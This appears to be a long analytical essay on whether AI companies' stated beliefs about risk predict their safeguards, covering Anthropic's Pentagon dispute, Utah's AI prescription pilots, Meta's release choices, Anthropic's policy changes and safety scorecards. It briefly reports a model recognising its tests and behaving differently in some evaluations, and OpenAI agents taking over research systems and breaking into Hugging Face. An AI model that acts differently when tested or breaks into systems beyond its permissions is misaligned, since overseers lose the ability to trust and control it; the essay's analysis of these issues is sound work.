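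The California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that Hegseth's designation broke the law he had relied on. But the Pentagon had also used a second law, from 2018, and that case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the supply chain risk label on September 25 by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk, noting that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked government users' requests. The California court had examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and attributed it to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model.

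Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three similar rulings since 2018. The label remains in force for now under the 2018 law, and it keeps Claude out of the department's systems and contractors' work for the department. Neither ruling depended on whether Claude is reliable enough to run a weapon.

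Anthropic kept the restriction even though it knew it could lose a large customer, which is some evidence that it meant what it said. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had not also benefited, but TechCentral.ie reported that Claude had surged in popularity with consumers.

It is less clear that the restriction made anyone safer. Amodei's claim covered all frontier systems, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors. If the department puts an equally unreliable model from another company into a weapon, Anthropic's refusal prevents almost none of the harm, so *r* in the rule p × r × L > C would be close to zero. Anthropic could reply that it is responsible for its own product, or that a public refusal might persuade others, but neither reply requires the restriction to prevent harm directly.

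### A hundred prescriptions without an error

In most uses, developers can respond to unreliability by adding a person instead of refusing the work. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health, whose AI can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, so a wrong choice should rarely do serious harm.

As Bruce (2026) describes in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, physicians review the AI's decisions in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the decisions afterwards. For later patients, they check a weekly sample.

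The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets a 12-month term for the pilot and states that Utah does not endorse the technology. It also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm the AI's outputs cause. This gives the company a financial reason to care about errors the physicians miss.

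Suppose that the first 100 cases contain no errors. If the AI's true error rate is *e* and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean record over *n* cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

For 100 cases this gives an *e* of about 3%, and for 500 cases about 0.6%. In other words, 100 clean cases show with 95% confidence that the AI is wrong for fewer than about 3 patients in 100, and 500 clean cases show that it is wrong for fewer than about 6 in 1,000. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases.)

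The first stage is a weak test by itself. An AI that made a mistake with one patient in every 100 would have a 37% chance of getting through the first stage without an error, but less than a 1% chance of getting through all 500 patients without one. A single error among the first 100 would raise the upper limit on its error rate from 3% to about 4.7%.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has set pass marks for a pilot with another company, Legion. Legion's AI passes the first stage if physicians agree with it in more than 98% of the first 250 cases, which they review in advance. It passes the second if they agree with it in more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. The AI could pass the first stage with four disagreements, and its true rate of disagreement might then be as high as 3.6%. It could pass the second with nine, and the true rate might then be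 as high as about 1.6%. Physicians review more cases in the Legion pilot than in Nolla's, but a bare pass would be weaker evidence of a low disagreement rate than 500 cases with no disagreements.

These calculations don't measure how bad an error is. If the AI missed a dangerous condition in one patient out of 5,000, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing no such case among the first 500. They also hold only if later patients resemble earlier ones and the company keeps using the same model. If Nolla switched to a new model, the 500 cases would show only how the old one performed.

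### Reviewers who stop finding errors

The calculation also depends on the physicians noticing every error. If they notice only half, 100 apparently clean cases show an error rate below about 6%, not 3%, and 500 show one below about 1.2%.

TechTarget reported early results from another Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Clinicians who reviewed the recommendations mostly agreed with them. This may mean the AI was right, or that the reviewers found it easier to agree. Utah could test which explanation is correct by asking some physicians to decide before they see the AI's answer, or by including a few deliberately wrong recommendations.

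Reviewers find it harder to stay careful as a model improves. A physician who checks 30 prescriptions a day and finds an error in one out of 20 has a reason to stay alert. If the error rate falls to one in 1,000, the same physician will go more than a month between errors and will probably begin to skim. The table uses invented figures to show what could happen.

| AI's error rate | Share of errors the reviewer catches | Errors that reach patients, per 1,000 |
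|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 5 |
| 1% | 50% | 5 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 4.5 |

In this example the AI becomes ten times as reliable, but patients are hardly any safer. People may also use a more reliable system far more often, so the total number of errors can rise while the error rate falls.

Checking fewer cases can be reasonable, since a physician's time is expensive and reviewing every acne cream prescription at an error rate of one in 1,000 may not be worth it. But a small sample reveals problems slowly. Suppose that Nolla's AI treats 1,000 patients a week with an error rate of 0.6%, and that physicians check 20 of those cases. They would have about an 11% chance of seeing an error each week, so they would take about nine weeks on average to find the first one. By then, more than 50 patients would have received a wrong prescription.

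### When the reason expires

A restriction based on a model's unreliability is no longer justified once the model is reliable enough. Comeau (2023) reports in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* that Microsoft raised the Bing limit to six turns after four days, and gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* covers a further increase. Four days is a short time to establish that the confusion had gone, so demand from users probably mattered too. The original reason could not have lasted anyway, because by 2026 models were working for hours on a single task.

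Utah decided in advance to loosen its checks on Nolla in steps, each tied to a number of patients. But Amodei gave no error rate at which he would accept autonomous weapons, so the two sides could disagree indefinitely about whether models were accurate enough. His claim was also about the systems of February 2026, and several stronger ones have come out since. Better scores in mathematics or coding don't show that the newer models can tell a soldier from a farmer, but Anthropic would need new evidence to keep saying that they can't.

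Such evidence would be hard to get. By the same arithmetic as in the Utah example, showing that a weapon picks the wrong target less than once in 10,000 decisions would take about 30,000 error-free trials in conditions that resemble a real battle.

Some objections would remain even if models stopped making mistakes. The Utah Medical Board (2026) complained that the state had not consulted it about the Doctronic pilot, and argued that each refill requires clinical judgement. An accurate AI might resolve the complaint about judgement but not the one about consultation. Greater accuracy will not resolve Anthropic's main objection to mass surveillance either.

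## Meta and Anthropic: what happened when stated views changed

If beliefs about limits drive safeguards, a company that changes its mind about its models should change how it protects and releases them. Meta and Anthropic have both raised their public estimates of what AI can do, and have published enough dated statements to compare with their decisions. Meta closed its best models and then promised to open them again. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even if other developers did not, although it thought its models were becoming more dangerous.

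### Why Meta opened its models

Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023, under a licence for researchers. According to GZERO Media, the company felt left behind by ChatGPT and LeCun proposed openness as a response, so competition was part of the decision from the beginning. Meta's lawyers warned that regulators might worry about criminals using the code.

Before Llama 2 came out that July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, answered safety concerns by pointing to the systems' limited abilities and to the much larger models at Google and OpenAI, The Decoder reported. He also thought that outsiders would find problems Meta had missed. But he said Meta would need to reconsider if AI reached superintelligence, meaning ability well beyond that of humans. Executives rarely say in advance which change of belief would alter a policy, so this statement is a useful test of whether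 policy changes when beliefs do.

Meta's leaders disagreed about whether to open source Llama 2. According to LeCun's account in French Tech Journal, they debated it every week, and he and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, argued vehemently for it. Zuckerberg finally said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." LeCun was on the winning side and told the story about three years later. He didn't describe his opponents' position, so it is hard to tell whether they were worried about misuse, the law or lost revenue.

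LeCun's case for openness rested on more than the models' weakness. In an interview before the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, covered in The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he said there was "no question" that machines would eventually surpass people in most areas, and he welcomed this. But he objected to a few companies claiming that only they could be trusted with the technology.

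| Date | Stated view | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Models are still limited, and superintelligence would mean rethinking openness | Llama 2, open weights |
| April–July 2024 | Open models are safer because more people can examine them | Llama 3 and 3.1, open weights |
| February–April 2025 | Meta's models cannot yet cause the catastrophes its framework lists | Llama 4, open weights |
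| July 2025 | Superintelligence is "in sight", so Meta must be careful about what it opens | Staff discuss a closed model |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark can reason, but lacks the autonomy to escape control | Muse Spark, closed |
| August 2026 | People will have superintelligence within a few years | Muse Glimmer, open weights, with a promise to open Muse Spark 1.2 |

### Meta's rules became stricter

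Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons (Meta, 2025). Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the listed attacks and Meta could not reduce the risk. It would release a model unless the model gave significant help towards an attack, and it said it intended to keep publishing its models.

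The word "uniquely" made the top threshold depend on what other companies had released. If a rival's model already gave an attacker the same help, Meta's model would not be the unique cause, so each dangerous release elsewhere would have made the next one easier to justify.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it in April 2026, drops that word. The test is now whether a model would "substantially contribute" to an attack, which is a lower bar. Meta also added loss of control to the list of risks and began assigning each model a risk level before accounting for its safeguards. One would expect these changes from a company that had come to think its models were more capable.

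Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains that the company used to train models to handle risky situations one by one. "Because Muse Spark can reason", Meta now also teaches the model why a response is safe, hoping that it will cope better with situations nobody foresaw. Meta's belief that the model can reason therefore led to a different kind of safeguard, as well as to more testing.

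In the same announcement, Meta makes an inability argument about loss of control. It says its tests confirmed that Muse Spark lacked the necessary autonomy. But Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* discloses that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model the testing group Apollo Research had seen. Meta found signs that this affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. That is somewhat reassuring, but "confirms" is a strong word to use about tests that the model could often identify.

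### Did superintelligence close Llama?

Zuckerberg's language changed in the summer of 2025. Meta had paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer. In a memo quoted by Quartz, Zuckerberg announced that superintelligence was "coming into sight", while LeCun, still his chief scientist, was publicly arguing that current methods could not match even an animal. On July 30, Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that the technology would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

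This looks like the condition he had set in 2023. He thought superintelligence was approaching, and Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed.

The commercial explanation is at least as good. In 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta could afford to give its models away because selling access to them was not its business. By December 2025, Meta was turning towards a model that it would charge for and might keep closed, according to Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025). *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Meta later put Muse Spark 1.1 on sale to outside developers, at a price Zuckerberg presented as an attack on his rivals' high margins.

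Openness had also brought Meta less than it had hoped. Llama gave it influence, but rivals earned more by selling access to closed models, and anyone could study or build on what Meta published. On an earnings call the same day as his July letter, Zuckerberg said Meta wrestled with whether sharing its largest models would mainly help competitors. Llama 4 had also done badly. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta reorganised its AI work after critics alleged that benchmark answers had contaminated the model's training data.

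The order of events slightly favours the commercial explanation. About two weeks before Zuckerberg's letter, the New York Times reported, in an article quoted by Siegler, that Wang and other senior staff had discussed dropping Behemoth, Meta's most powerful open model, for a closed one. Meta also did not give danger as its reason for keeping the weights private when it announced Muse Spark's safeguards in April 2026.

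The disputes reported around LeCun's departure in November 2025 were about research, and they don't show that Meta closed its models because it had stopped believing him. He has said that he left because Meta pulled his research group into short-term work and talked of restricting publications. The Decoder reported that he had considered stepping down in September, partly over the appointment of another chief scientist.

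### Opening up again

August 2026 provides a better test, because Zuckerberg's estimate of AI's capabilities rose while Meta's release policy became more open. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he expects people to be using superintelligence "in the next few years". By his 2023 reasoning, this should have made Meta more reluctant to publish weights, but on the same day it released Muse Glimmer, a group of small open models that run on a laptop. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

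Publishing the weights of Muse Glimmer is compatible with caution, since small models can usually do less harm. Publishing those of Muse Spark 1.2 is harder to reconcile with caution, because the product filters and live monitoring that Meta described in April do not come with downloaded weights. Anthropic warned in its 2025 rules that a model with published weights might never pass the company's tests for resistance to misuse, because further training easily removes safeguards.

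Zuckerberg defends his position by arguing that safety comes from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent hacker, he says, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would fix the flaws first. On this view, a model's capability is a reason to share it rather than restrict it. The argument depends on defence keeping up with attack, which is plausible for software that people can update overnight but less plausible for a new pathogen, because defenders have to develop a vaccine and get it to millions of people.

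On biology, Zuckerberg notes that people have long been able to make harmful compounds and have rarely done so. He writes that Meta should adjust if harmful examples begin to emerge. That would be reasonable for a model on Meta's own servers, but Meta can't adjust copies that other people have already downloaded.

He also gives a plainer reason for the timing, that Meta's new AI division is now "up and running". *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggests other reasons: the company's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and openness would set Meta apart and reassure investors. On this evidence, Meta's view of capability predicts the content of its safety framework fairly well, but its decisions about open weights fit its commercial position better. The essay does announce one check on those decisions, which is that Meta's independent directors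 will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic's estimates of what its models could do rose steadily. In May 2025 it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a known weapon, and by April 2026 it considered Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release. Between those dates it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy.

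Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, required the company to restrict a model if it crossed a threshold before the necessary safeguards were ready. If temporary measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was theft, delete its weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough. These promises applied whatever other companies did, except that a footnote let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

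Version 3.0, in force from February 24, 2026, made something like that exception the normal rule. Anthropic now lists what it will do by itself separately from what the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the second list alone. Its new safety roadmap contains public goals that are "not hard commitments". It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or strong evidence that every relevant competitor can show its own models are safe. It admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies.

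Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was ambiguity in its test results. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but few people are persuaded by ambiguous results. The second was a political climate hostile to regulation, which made governments unlikely to require the same safeguards of every company soon. The third was that some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable states, may be impossible for any company to achieve alone.

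### Realism or retreat?

Anthropic's defenders can say that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because version 2.2 required a higher level of protection for the most dangerous models but left most of its details to a future update. They can also argue that a company that stopped alone would leave the lead to less careful developers. The new policy adds a risk report every three to six months and outside review in certain cases. It also requires approval by the board and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, when Anthropic justifies a major risk mainly by pointing to its competitors.

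The strongest objection is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would set the company back. Anthropic dropped the promise as that point approached, and conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared, a careful company pausing while others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic's first reason for the change is also weak. Ambiguous test results make it harder to persuade others, but Anthropic had already shown with Opus 4 that it could respond to ambiguity by adding safeguards. The other two reasons are better, though the footnote had already covered the case of a reckless rival.

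Anthropic's old rules set a threshold for AI that caused, or was projected to cause, two years of progress in one year. A model over that threshold needed at least enough security to stop state-level attackers from stealing it. Version 3.0 recommends about that level of security to the industry, while Anthropic itself commits to measures including ambitious security research and central records of its AI development. As Zinner reported, the company decided nine months later that it had met its threshold for automated research because of what it expected from future models. Under the old rules, Anthropic would probably have had to restrict its work if its security had not been good enough.

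On November 18, 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It criticised the company for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. People with such different aims can't all have wanted Anthropic to pause, so the signatures are stronger evidence of distrust of the company than of support for the old policy.

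So far, there is clearer evidence that Anthropic weakened its promises than that it weakened its safeguards. It kept its protections against known weapons, and it restricted Mythos Preview when no rule required it to. Fear of losing customers doesn't fully explain the weaker promises, because in the same week that version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic refused the Department of War's terms and lost its government business. But it has not publicly faced the choice that the old promise addressed, between stopping while others continue and going ahead without adequate safeguards.

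### How a rival changes the calculation

Anthropic's argument about competition fits the earlier rule that a safeguard is worth building if *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*. The company that adopts a safeguard bears the cost, *C*. But if attackers can turn to a rival's unprotected model, the safeguard prevents much less of the harm, so *r* falls. *C* may also rise, because customers who dislike the safeguard can switch to a rival.

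Take the $10 million filter again, with an expected loss of $500 million if the model is dangerous. Suppose three-quarters of the harm the filter would have prevented now happens through a rival's model, and the filter also drives away $40 million of business.

| Situation | Share of harm prevented (r) | Cost (C) | Build if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable rival | 80% | $10 million | 2.5% |
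| Attackers can switch to a rival | 20% | $10 million | 10% |
| Customers can switch too | 20% | $50 million | 50% |

A developer that puts the chance of danger at 30% would build the filter in the first two situations but not in the third. Its belief is the same in all three, so an observer who inferred the belief from the missing filter would be wrong. If the rival had to install the filter too, both companies would be back in the first situation, so a company may sincerely ask for a law requiring a safeguard that it won't adopt alone.

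This applies mainly to misuse. A rival's poor containment would not have reduced the damage when OpenAI's agents took over part of the company's own research systems. Competition should therefore put more pressure on filters and slow releases than on protections for the developer's own systems, although those protections still take time.

OpenAI's rules have allowed for this problem since April 2025, with a clause that lets the company adjust its requirements when a rival releases a high-risk system with weaker protections. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported mixed reactions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Marcus took the clause as a sign that competition rather than safety governed OpenAI's decisions. Others praised the company for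 publishing an updated framework at all.

The clause is partly reasonable, because a filter that every attacker can avoid protects few people. But two companies with such clauses could each cite the other to justify loosening its safeguards. OpenAI's clause requires it to admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival, which would slow this down but not prevent it. Companies do sometimes act alone despite competition. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks without waiting for others to do so.

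### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) that a race can be dangerous even if nobody in it misjudges the danger. In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *x* − *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

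A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it scores 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at *e* = 1 a safe win by another team is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it an expected score of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s. It will hold back only if

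(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ / e, or full safety if that is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.2 while the lead stays at 0.2, the leader chooses full safety.

Their main result is that more teams and more enmity can both increase the risk. Extra teams add risk partly because they tend to narrow the gap between the two most capable teams. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, that gap averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five. More surprisingly, the risk can also rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind can see how little safety it has to give up to win.

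The model is highly simplified, with a single winner, no regulators, and no way for teams to gain customers by being safer. But companies do talk about their lead in this way. Anthropic promises that if it is clearly ahead, it will delay until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Zuckerberg calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable" and warns that a month's delay could erase America's lead, but he allows that a longer lead might leave time for safer solutions. For both, how cautious they can be depends on who is behind them and how close those rivals are.

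### When interest shapes the belief

Commercial interest can also change the belief itself. Someone whose company would profit from publishing a model has a reason to think it harmless, and may sincerely come to believe that. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. It differs from lying because the person believes the conclusion, so even a record of the company's private opinions might not reveal the bias.

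Zuckerberg's views have often suited Meta's position. He stressed the weakness of current models when Meta was giving away a smaller one, announced that superintelligence was in sight while he was hiring expensive researchers to build it, and, when Meta needed to stand out from its closed rivals, argued that sharing it would keep people safe. PPC Land points out that his essay of more than 6,500 words never mentions advertising, Meta's main source of income. His views may still have been accurate, since models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026 and people with nothing to sell raised their estimates too.

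LeCun accuses the other side of the same thing. He thinks companies such as Anthropic exaggerate the danger to get open models banned. His own opinion of language models put him at odds with Meta's chief executive and has not changed since he left the company, which suggests that his employer's interests did not produce it. But he now runs a company developing an alternative to language models, so he has a new interest in holding that opinion.

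Timing can help detect motivated belief. If a company changes its view after a test result, the test is a likely cause, but a change that follows a new business plan, with no new evidence about the models, is suspicious. Meta discussed closed models only weeks before Zuckerberg expressed caution publicly, and his memo on superintelligence came before both.

Double standards are better evidence, because outsiders can sometimes observe them directly. For example, when Anthropic surveyed staff about Opus 4.6, it went back to those whose answers implied more risk but not to the others. A commercial motive could affect a result this way without anyone intending it, though this doesn't prove there was one. Researchers could also give the same test results to people with and without shares in the company, hiding which model produced them. If the shareholders consistently reached the more profitable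 conclusion, financial interest would be the likely reason.

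## Whether stated views predict conduct across companies

The cases of Meta and Anthropic show how each company behaved as its own views changed. Comparing companies instead tests whether developers whose leaders see the most danger in AI also protect their models best. That prediction holds up well when protection means a published set of rules, but less well as the protection becomes more expensive.

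### Two scorecards

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and current harms. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A (4 points) to F (0) in the areas they knew best, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades. Anthropic scored highest at 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F.

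Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed only what companies had promised in writing. They scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion if it never mentioned the practice, and a firm promise scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The standard was demanding, but a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

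Both scorecards leave out a lot. The institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and it can't judge how well companies protect their models' weights, because they rarely disclose this. Its evidence also stops a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI's first place in risk assessment doesn't reflect the attack. Stelling and colleagues check whether a promise exists, not whether it is any good or whether the company keeps it, so a company with strong private practices and a thin public document would score badly. They also scored frameworks that Anthropic and Meta have since replaced.

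The scorers have interests too. The Future of Life Institute runs a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, according to a list of its projects beside its article *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. In a summary of its index, the institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Two of the seven experts founded or run advocacy groups. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, gave the institute $10 million in 2015, but the institute gave his company a failing grade, which does not suggest favouritism. Stelling and her co-authors did their work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that, as they disclosed, had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. SaferAI also supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for the framework section of the institute's index, so the two scorecards are not fully independent.

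The biggest problem with using the index for this comparison is that it partly grades companies on what they say. Companies gain credit if their leaders speak publicly about catastrophic risks, if they endorse a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised, and if they answer the institute's survey. A link between warnings and grades could therefore be partly circular. This has little effect on the ranking, because all three indicators belong to information sharing, one of the six areas, and averaging the published letter grades without that area only makes Alibaba and Z.ai swap places.

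### Eight companies side by side

The table covers eight companies. For each, it lists the index's letter grade for safety frameworks, the overall percentage score from Stelling and colleagues, and the tests the company published for its flagship model in the index.

| Company | Stated view | Framework | Safety staff or spending | Dangerous-capability tests | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026: society may not be mature enough for the power AI will bring | B−, 34% | Several teams, no headcount | Weapons and AI research, with verdicts; cyber, without one | Hosted, with the strongest models restricted |
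| OpenAI | November 2025: the risks of superintelligence are "potentially catastrophic" | C+, 33% | Several teams, no headcount | Weapons and cyber, with verdicts | Mostly hosted |
| Google DeepMind | 2025: it is unclear how controllable superintelligence will be | C, 20% | No headcount | Weapons and cyber, with verdicts | Mostly hosted |
| Meta | August 2026: people will have superintelligence within a few years | C−, 21% | Several teams, no headcount | Weapons and cyber, with verdicts | Flagship closed at first, open weights promised |
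| xAI | Spring 2026: AI "could kill us all" | D, 16% | No evidence of a meaningful safety team | Weapons and cyber, without verdicts | Mostly hosted |
| Microsoft | October 2026: treat advanced models as insiders who might err | Not graded, 18% | Over 400 people on "responsible AI" in 2024 | Not in the index | Hosted, with some small open models |
| Apple | June 2025: its researchers suggest current methods may face fundamental barriers | Not among the twelve | No headcount | Not in the index | Built into its own products |
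| DeepSeek | November 2025: a researcher warns of "dangerous" effects on jobs and society | F, no framework | No headcount | None | Open weights |

The column on staff and spending is the least informative, although spending is the best evidence of a company's priorities. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff work mainly on safety. Five companies answered its survey, but only Z.ai gave a number ("10+"). Microsoft's figure comes from its own *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) and covers much more than catastrophic risk.

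Announcements about resources can also mislead. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. In a table based only on the announcement, OpenAI's conduct would have appeared to match its words.

### Matches and mismatches

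The number of companies whose conduct matches their stated views depends on what counts as conduct. Here, a company "warns" if its leaders have said publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. All the companies in the table warn except Apple and DeepSeek. Meta met this definition only recently, and Microsoft meets it because of what its leaders have said about control.

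A company that warns matches its words if it takes the precaution in question, and a company that doesn't warn matches if it doesn't.

| Precaution | Companies compared | Matches | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety framework | 8 | 8 | None |
| Publishes a verdict on its flagship against its own thresholds | 7, without Microsoft | 6 | xAI |
| Has kept its earlier pledge to pause alone | 4 | 0 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |

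The third row is based on the institute's finding that all four companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came too close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that began to weaken before governments had built a lasting replacement. Around the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But each wanted other leading companies, including Chinese ones, to stop too.

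Publishing a framework takes few resources, testing a model takes more, and a company that pauses alone could lose its place in the market. A company's stated concern is a good predictor of whether it will publish a framework and test its models, but it doesn't predict at all whether the company will pause. Companies can defend their present position by arguing that a lone pause achieves little, but that doesn't explain why they made the pledges.

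Lobbying is another measure of conduct, and how well stated views predict it depends on whose views are taken to represent the company. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has compared the risks of AI to climate change. Sundar Pichai, who runs its parent company, Google, told a 2025 summit that the biggest risk could be missing out. Google opposed California's SB 1047, a safety bill that never became law, and trade groups that represent Google fought a later California bill, SB 53, and SB 315 in Illinois. Hassabis's views alone would have been a fairly good guide to Google DeepMind's testing but a poor guide to Google's lobbying.

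OpenAI's stated views and its lobbying have changed together. In 2023 Sam Altman asked US senators to license powerful models. By 2025 he was describing the arrival of superintelligence as "impressive but manageable", and he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". He may have changed his view of regulation because he came to see less danger, or OpenAI's interests may have changed both views. The company's record is mixed, since it endorsed the Illinois bill in 2026.

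### xAI and a founder who warns

Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other company leader. He called it humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, told senators in 2023 that there was some chance it would kill everyone, and in 2024 put the chance of AI going bad at 10% to 20%. If warnings predicted safeguards, his company xAI would rank near the top of both scorecards.

xAI failed the institute's index, falling from fourth place to seventh since the previous edition. The reviewers found that its tests had "gaping holes", with no data on automated AI research. They also found no procedure that linked crossing a threshold to a decision about release. For the first time, xAI did not answer the institute's survey.

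xAI's record on safety reports is worse than those grades suggest. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests, although it had promised to share its results. It published a card about six weeks later. A draft of xAI's framework had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's scores on cyber tests exceeded them. xAI left these thresholds out of the final framework, which it published in August. A company that intended to act on its thresholds would have explained why it removed them, although the order of events doesn't prove that xAI removed them because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

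At Grok 4's launch, Musk called the model better than PhD level in every academic subject. So although his warnings are mostly about future AI, it is hard to believe he thought Grok 4 itself was too weak to need much protection.

A better defence is that Musk sees danger but thinks one company's restraint won't reduce it. In 2024 he supported SB 1047, which would have bound xAI along with its rivals. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a developer rationally skips a safeguard when acting alone but would accept it if the law required it. xAI also entered the market late and had customers to win. But competition is a poor excuse for the missing model card, which would have taken little work, or for the company's failure to prevent the misuse that led reviewers to give it an F for current harms. The reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including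 minors.

xAI lags less in the precautions that matter most for catastrophic risk than its overall ranking suggests. It came fifth of nine in both risk assessment and safety frameworks, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba, and ranked below them overall in large part because of its poor grade for current harms. Even so, fifth place is much lower than Musk's warnings would lead anyone to expect.

### Microsoft and the question of consciousness

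Microsoft seems to be the opposite case, with a low opinion of AI and strict rules for it. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. Yet the company's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, 2026). It would require a model to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

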